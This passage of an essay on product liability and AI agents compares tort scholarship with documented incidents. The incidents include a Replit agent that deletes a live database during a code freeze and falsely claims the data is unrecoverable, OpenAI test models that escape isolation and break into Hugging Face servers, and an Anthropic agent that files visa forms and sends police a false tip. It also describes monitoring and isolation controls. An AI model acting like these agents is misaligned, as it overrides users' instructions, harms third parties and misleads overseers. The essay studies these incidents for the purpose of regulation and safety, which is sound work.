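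Graham found little evidence that the growth of liability had been necessary for the safety improvements. Regulation, customer demand and engineers' sense of professional duty would probably have produced them anyway. In some cases, though, lawsuits seemed to have brought a change sooner, partly through bad publicity, and introducing a safety feature a few years earlier can save many lives. An analysis of road deaths showed no clear effect of liability. Case studies depend heavily on the researcher's judgment about what would otherwise have happened.

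### "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability"

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell built a general argument on findings like Graham's. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) considers three possible benefits of this kind of law and asks how much each adds to what society already has:

- Liability might make products safer. But manufacturers of widely sold products already fear losing customers after an accident, and regulators already set standards for many of them.
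- It might raise the price of risky products, so that people buy fewer of them. But the price also rises to cover legal costs, which can put people off products that are worth buying.
- It compensates victims. But many have health or life insurance that pays part of their losses more cheaply.

Polinsky and Shavell weigh these benefits against the legal costs, which are about as large as the payments to victims. The few statistical studies they found, on cars, light aircraft and a childhood vaccine, had not shown that liability made products safer. They conclude that the costs of liability may well exceed its benefits for widely sold products where regulation and market pressure are strong. They do not extend this conclusion to products where both are weak.

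John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a handful of studies detecting no effect cannot show that there is none, especially when the effect is so hard to isolate. Regulators are often short of money and information and open to lobbying, and lawsuits have exposed dangers that regulators missed. Insurance leaves many losses uncovered. They also argue that someone injured by a defective product has a right to hold its maker to account, so total costs and benefits do not settle the matter.

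Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Polinsky and Shavell replied that the legal costs are large and certain while the gain in safety is not, so supporters of liability should have to show the gain. Goldberg and Zipursky want stronger evidence before anyone takes a right away from injured people. Galasso and Luo later found safer designs in medical devices, an industry the FDA was already regulating, which slightly supports Goldberg and Zipursky. The sceptical argument does not apply to table saws, because no federal rule required the brake and most customers did not choose it.

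### From saws and implants to agents

Software is much easier to change after sale than a saw. Manufacturers told CPSC that redesigning one model would cost $100,000 to $700,000 and take one to three years, and a large saw stays in use for more than 20 years. An agent developer can send a new approval gate to every customer in an update. A successful lawsuit could therefore improve agents already in use, whereas Osorio's could at best have improved the next generation of saws. But a developer can also remove the gate in the next update. And however easy a gate is to install, clerks must still spend time on approvals, while a saw brake adds no work for its user until it goes off.

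There is far less data on accidents involving AI agents. CPSC could estimate saw injuries from a national sample of hospitals, and Galasso and Luo could draw on millions of reports to the FDA. Harms from agents, such as a stolen payment or a deleted database, don't appear in hospital records, and a firm that has lost money may prefer to keep quiet. The FDA's hidden database suggests that liability will be weak where such incidents stay private. A rule requiring developers to publish serious incidents would therefore help victims sue as well as inform regulators.

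The experience of implant suppliers is most relevant to model developers. Small agent developers often cannot pay large damages, so victims have a reason to sue the company behind the model, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. But DuPont could leave the implant business at almost no cost, while a model developer earns much of its income from companies that build on its models, so it would be more likely to refuse certain customers or uses than to withdraw altogether. A model developer can also make its models better at resisting forged instructions, whereas DuPont could not redesign a jaw implant. A missing approval gate, though, is the agent developer's choice, and making the model developer pay for it would repeat the mistake that Congress corrected in 1998.

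The aircraft study suggests that manufacturer liability can make customers less careful. Pilots seem to have taken more care once nobody could sue the manufacturer, even though they already risked their lives in a crash. A firm that uses an invoice agent risks only money, so a promise of full compensation might reduce its care even more.

Polinsky and Shavell rely on market pressure from customers, which does not protect people who are not customers. A table saw mostly injures its user, who can decide whether a brake is worth the money, although Osorio's employer had chosen his saw. An agent can harm a supplier, a patient or a stranger on a gym's waiting list. These people have no contract with the developer and no say in which agent the deployer buys. Polinsky and Shavell's argument against liability therefore does not apply where no safety rule covers the agent either.

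## What made developers change their safeguards after two incidents

AI agents have a much shorter accident record than saws or implants, but two incidents are documented well enough to compare the pressure on each developer with the changes it made to its safeguards. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building apps, deleted a customer's live database. A year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The dates rule out some explanations for the new safeguards.

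### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary English and the agent wrote the code. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

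Nothing enforced those warnings. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for an app's previews, tests and live data, so an agent that could change test data could also erase real data. The agent also wrongly stated that nobody could recover the records, but Lemkin restored them himself. The app was only a demonstration, although it held real data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July 2025 in a post that NDTV reproduced. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that Replit had begun separating test databases from live ones over the weekend. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. According to SaaStr, Replit's main announcements came within 72 hours of the incident and included easier recovery from backups and a planning mode that let users discuss changes with the agent without it making any. Digital Watch's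 *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that Replit then made separate databases standard for new apps.

The separation is an interlock. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the live data but cannot modify the production database. Changes to the database's structure go live only when the user publishes a new version and approves them. A careless user could still approve a change that removes data, but publishing is much rarer than running a command, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem. Replit did less about code freezes. SaaStr points out that the planning mode does not truly enforce one, because the user can only choose not to let the agent work.

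Neither Lemkin's account nor the report by Fortune (2025) mentions a lawsuit or a regulator, and 72 hours would have left little time for either. Replit may have worried about future claims, but it had little to fear from a claim by Lemkin, who had recovered his data and lost mainly working time.

Replit had more reason to worry about sales because Lemkin had been describing the experiment on social media, where any business considering Replit could read his posts. He asked how anyone could use the agent for live work if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". The case fits Polinsky and Shavell's argument that manufacturers already fear losing customers after an accident.

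But conditions are rarely so favorable to customer pressure. Lemkin was a paying customer with a large audience, and nobody doubted whose agent had deleted the data. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list had neither advantage. The pressure also came only after the accident, even though professional programmers already routinely kept test and live data apart. And one developer's embarrassment did not lead every other developer to adopt the precaution. Nine months later, in the incident that Lieu recounts, an agent deleted another company's production database.

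### The warnings OpenAI missed

The isolation around several OpenAI models failed during cybersecurity tests. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI had received warnings for weeks. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, fixed some of the weaknesses and let the tests resume. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of that response did not understand how significant the agents' actions were.

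Hugging Face found the breach before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it traced the breach to its own agents. It announced this a day later.

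OpenAI already had a precaution that might have prevented the breach, but it had not applied it to the tests involved. It monitored many of its training runs, and most of its staff's use of coding agents, with software that checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident.

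OpenAI had also run the test without some of the protections used in its commercial products, because a test of hacking ability needs a model that will try to hack. But monitoring would have interfered little with the test. OpenAI already had this precaution, and it might have prevented a serious loss. Under the Hand formula, those facts would give Hugging Face a fairly strong negligence argument, at least on the question of reasonable care.

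### The August safeguards

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work involving Astra, then an unreleased model with advanced hacking skills, until it could meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later it announced tighter isolation, continuous security testing and monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026).

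OpenAI added details on 26 August:

- Monitoring of written reasoning became compulsory in training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- New network controls are meant to ensure that one compromised program cannot, by itself, give a model access to the internet.
- Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

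Like the US microwave oven standard, the network controls allow for the failure of one part. The rule on pausing makes staff's doubt a reason to stop, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A person is slower than an interlock but might have been fast enough in July. The agents took just under 13 hours to extend their access from one part of Hugging Face's systems to several others, according to a passage from OpenAI's technical report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

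OpenAI acknowledged that these changes caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | Finds that its own models were responsible and announces it |
| 23–25 July | Two congressmen introduce the AI Kill Switch Act; AI executives and Hugging Face demand details | Promises a technical report |
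| 31 July–18 August | The European Commission is in talks with OpenAI | Pauses work on Astra and announces stricter isolation and monitoring |
| By 26 August | State attorneys general ask OpenAI to keep documents; Alabama's sends a subpoena | Publishes the report and the rule on pausing |
| September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on liability; a nonprofit sues | Calls the lawsuit meritless |
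| November | California sues | Replies that the state has singled it out |

The nonprofit sued six weeks after the August announcement, so the lawsuit cannot have caused those safeguards, and neither can the Senate hearing. Expecting to be sued could have, since when attorneys general ask a company to keep documents, it is usually because they may want them as evidence. A company in OpenAI's position would also have known about the heavy fines in the AI Kill Switch Act.

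Publicity was just as strong a pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information. A day later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

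OpenAI also had internal reasons to change its safeguards. Its agents had broken into its own systems too and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, a problem a company would want to fix even if no outsider had been harmed. OpenAI also attributes some of the new safeguards to Astra's abilities, which might have counted as a critical risk under its voluntary safety policy. Fear of liability, bad publicity, the threat of new laws and self-protection were all reasons to strengthen safeguards in August, and the dates cannot show how much each one mattered.

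The period before the breach is more informative. Laws against hacking and negligence already applied to OpenAI in June, but they did not lead it to monitor these tests or to stop them after the alert. No safety rule required it to do either. This is some evidence that existing liability was too weak or too uncertain to make OpenAI use a precaution it already had. However, the failure may have been due less to incentives than to communication, because the people who saw the warnings and the people who could have acted on them did not share what they knew. Either a clearer threat of damages or a rule on who must stop a test might have led OpenAI to fix that problem earlier.

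In both cases, the developer changed its design after publicity and before any lawsuit over the incident. But both incidents became public. Developers may have fixed other faults that outsiders never heard about, and may have ignored some because outsiders didn't know about them.

### A lawsuit that asks for a limit

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that the company broke the state's computer crime law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that no earlier public case seems to have tried to make an AI company answer in court for damage done by its own runaway agents. LASST is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face has not joined the lawsuit.

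Hugging Face would have been the obvious plaintiff, since the computer crime law lets the owner of a damaged system sue for compensation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, thinks there are "structural reasons" why Hugging Face has not sued. He did not name them in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, but OpenAI is one of Hugging Face's customers, and companies often avoid suing those they do business with. Delangue instead sought compensation out of court when he asked for computing power. If OpenAI agreed, it would bear some of the cost of the harm, but there would be no judgment showing other developers what the law requires of them.

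LASST is relying instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice only if they have lost money or property. LASST argues that its staff had to divert dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court held that an organisation can sue if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST's argument is therefore reasonable, even though OpenAI could answer that the briefings were voluntary. The court will still have to decide whether they qualify.

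Proving what OpenAI knew is harder. AB 316 keeps the company from simply blaming its AI, but the computer crime law covers only those who "knowingly" gain access without permission or cause someone else to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind. The alerts in May and June support the claim that staff knew agents were escaping their limits, but they do not prove that anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI says it traced to its agents only on 20 July.

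Much of LASST's evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and from an outside investigation that OpenAI helped arrange. This somewhat supports the objection that liability discourages openness, since a plaintiff used OpenAI's detailed account only a month after it appeared.

#### What an injunction would do

LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

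An injunction has features of both approaches. It comes from a lawsuit about past harm, but like a safety rule, it bars the company from certain conduct before anyone else is hurt. If the company disobeys, the court can hold it in contempt and fine it without a new victim having to prove a loss.

The order that LASST requests would still be a weak interlock rule. It would bind only OpenAI, and it would require a result without specifying any isolation or monitoring. Because it includes the word "knowingly", OpenAI could also argue that an escape nobody had noticed did not violate it. An order to monitor every test of a model with hacking skills would do more to improve the design of safeguards, since an inspector could check compliance before an escape. But the judge would then have to choose and supervise the precautions, which is a regulator's job, and most courts have no engineers.

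OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". News outlets had not reported a ruling in the case by early December.

#### California's own case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same incident on 16 November (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Bonta argues that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled people about it, and compares its conduct to a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to impose penalties based on what the company earned from the riskiest parts of its business.

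This case avoids LASST's standing problem because an attorney general can bring a nuisance claim on the public's behalf. It could also combine a court-ordered limit with a financial incentive. In a lawsuit that began before the breach, Florida's attorney general has gone further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

OpenAI told Bonta that it had been singled out when other major AI companies faced similar problems. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests. This does little to excuse OpenAI, but it is a good argument for a general rule that would apply to all three companies.

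### Harm that nobody notices

Developers are paying attention to the legal risk. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The warning is only weak evidence that liability affects design, since companies routinely list risks to protect themselves against shareholder claims. But a developer that has disclosed a risk to investors can hardly claim in court that it never considered it.

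Harmful actions by an AI agent can also go unnoticed for months. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal research agents had tried to complete US visa application forms and had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn reports that neither action had much effect. Officials never processed the visa forms because the agent had left some fields blank, and the police's system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't tell the governments involved until months afterwards, apparently because it had only just found the incidents while searching old logs.

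Liability does little about this kind of harm. A victim has to notice the harm and find out who caused it. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, could not identify the model that had broken in. Suppose a developer's agents take 1,000 unauthorised actions, each causing $500 of harm. If victims notice one in five and can trace half of those to the developer, it will pay at most $50,000 of the $500,000, or 10%. That is far below the share at which the approval gate in the invoice example became worthwhile.

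In theory, courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by ten, as Shavell's formula suggests. But the developer would then have ten times as much to lose by revealing an incident that appears only in its own logs. Multiplied damages would work better if developers that promptly reported their own incidents paid only ordinary damages.

An interlock prevents harm whether or not anyone would have noticed it. If Anthropic's agent had been limited to a short list of approved websites, it could not have submitted a visa form or a police tip, and nobody would have needed to read the logs. The example supports Shavell's preference for regulation where victims do not notice the harm.

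Regulators still need to know when an interlock fails. OpenAI had tested its isolation before the breach and believed it worked, so an inspector who visited in April would probably have approved it. A regulator that never hears about escapes will keep accepting a control that models can already get around. A rule on isolation would therefore need to come with monitoring and a duty to report failures, even those that do no visible damage.

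After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House ordered the leading AI companies to reveal any known incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. Kahn describes this as the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on these companies. But the order covers only known incidents, so a company that never searches its logs would have nothing to report.
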